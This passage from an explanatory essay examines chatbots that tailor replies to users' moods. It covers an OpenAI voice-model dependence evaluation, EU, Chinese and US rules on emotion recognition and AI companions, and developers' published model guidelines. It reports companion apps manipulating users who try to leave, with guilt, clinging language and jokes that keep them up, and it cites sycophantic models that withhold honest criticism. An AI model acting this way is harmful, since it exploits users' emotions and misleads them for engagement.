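The system card doesn't define the score, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar test for text. A model checks each reply for content that OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment disallows. A score of 1 means every reply passed. If the voice test works the same way, GPT-Live-1 failed on 18 of every 100 prompts, compared with 12 for the older system.

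OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing voice models weren't yet giving ideal responses, so the result doesn't mean that 18% of ordinary replies encourage dependence. The real prompts came from users who had agreed to share their audio. For the synthetic prompts, OpenAI wrote difficult cases based on its safety policies and converted them to speech.

The drop from 0.88 to 0.82 is not statistically significant and could be chance. However, choosing prompts that had given the older models trouble should have favoured the new one, which makes even a small drop more surprising. OpenAI notes that the real prompts include longer histories, ambiguous situations and users who keep pushing the model towards unsafe replies. A dependent user might talk to the model in similar conditions, so the real prompts are probably the better guide to how it would respond to them.

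A pass means only that a reply stayed within OpenAI's policy. The bedtime joke might pass if the grader took it for harmless teasing, and the score wouldn't measure whether the joke kept anyone awake.

### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of their physical or behavioural characteristics. Faces and voices can supply such data, but the words of a message can't. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices likewise exclude systems that infer emotion from what someone writes, but include those that infer it from how someone types.

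The definition therefore doesn't appear to cover a chatbot that guesses from "third rejection today lol" that the user is hurt. It may cover one that makes the same guess from the user's flat voice, although a developer could argue that a general voice assistant isn't intended to infer emotions.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission reads it as covering only systems that use such data, so an employer's text chatbot could apparently estimate moods from workers' messages without breaching it. Elsewhere, organisations that use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it, a duty the Act scheduled to start in August 2026.

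The Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies to text as well as voice. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion can be the technique's objective or its effect, so a company can't escape the ban merely by denying that it intended the distortion. But the technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A joke that delays someone's sleep by 80 seconds wouldn't meet that threshold, but months of pressure on a suicidal user might.

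China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 required emotional companionship services to provide an easy way out and forbade them from obstructing users who wanted to leave. It also barred providers from making dependence a design goal and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The EU restricts mood inference in some settings, but the Chinese draft required it as part of protecting users. Providers had to assess users' emotions and level of dependence and step in when these became extreme.

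US state laws have focused on disclosure and suicide. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires break reminders and limits on sexual content. Neither law sets rules for how a companion may respond when an adult says goodbye.

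Disclosing that the chatbot is an AI would do little to reduce the bedtime joke's effect. Jessie's participants knew they were talking to an AI, and many still answered its pleas politely.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also write their own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude publicly describe how each company wants its models to behave, and both call for a warm assistant that doesn't flatter. The Model Spec lists knowing when to make a joke among the skills of good conversation, and the constitution says Claude should be able to play and have fun where appropriate.

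In October 2025, OpenAI added a section about respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could add to isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. We return to such a person because it does us good, not because we feel compelled to.

The documents differ more on manipulation. The Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation. The constitution allows Claude to appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's ideal for emotions. It also treats reluctance to disclose an influence as a warning sign, much as Susser and colleagues might.

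It also applies this to businesses that build products on Claude. A business may give Claude a personality, but may not have it manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions. Claude is supposed to refuse if a companion app instructs it to make users feel guilty for going to bed.

These documents state aims that a model can fail to meet. OpenAI's document already warned against flattery when the company released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. Writing a rule against fostering reliance is also easier than telling from a single reply whether a joke fosters it.

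### Is adapting to mood just good manners?

People constantly adjust what they say to how others feel. If you tell a colleague about three rejections, they probably won't mention their own promotion, and may risk a small joke instead. We don't usually call this manipulation, and someone who didn't do it would seem rude. By this argument, a chatbot that adapts to a user's mood is only doing what we expect of any decent companion, and one that ignored the mood would be worse. In the phone-call experiment, the emergency dispatchers ended the call with a crying person, which shows what failing to adapt can look like.

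Some of what De Freitas and colleagues call manipulation falls within ordinary manners. Hosts often say "You're leaving already?" to guests without anyone thinking it manipulative. Replies suggesting that the user was leaving too soon made up 34% of the manipulative ones. Excluding these, about a quarter of all replies from the five apps still used some other tactic. Some of those tactics, such as describing grabbing the user's arm or claiming to exist only for the user, go beyond what most hosts would do.

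The comparison with a host also leaves out that the host's protest is a ritual, and that the host fetches the guest's coat when the guest says again that it's late. A host doesn't earn more if the guest stays, either. A waiter may be a better comparison for a commercial chatbot, since a waiter's jokes can be both friendly and good for tips. Most diners accept this because they know about the tips and can leave when they like.

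The evidence supports the good-manners argument when a chatbot adapts its tone. The engaging voice didn't make people more dependent on average, and Flourish shows that a companion can respond to a goodbye without manipulation. The argument is weaker when mood changes the content of a reply. Models withheld more criticism when given a note that the user was sad or lonely. Friends do that too, but a user who asks for an honest opinion of their conduct may not know that their mood has changed the answer.

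It is weakest for timing. A chatbot can use the same knowledge of the user to help them leave. When the user types "ok, off to bed", it could reply, "Good plan. Nobody can reject you while you're asleep." That joke is as tailored as the one about a fourth rejection, and perhaps as funny, but it encourages the user to go to bed.

Researchers could test tailoring separately from manipulation by randomly giving users a tailored joke that asks them to stay, a tailored joke that lets them go or a plain goodbye. They would measure how long people stayed, how well the reply suited their mood and, the next morning, whether they were glad they had stayed. If the joke that lets people go suited their mood just as well, a company couldn't defend the joke that asks them to stay as necessary to match their mood.
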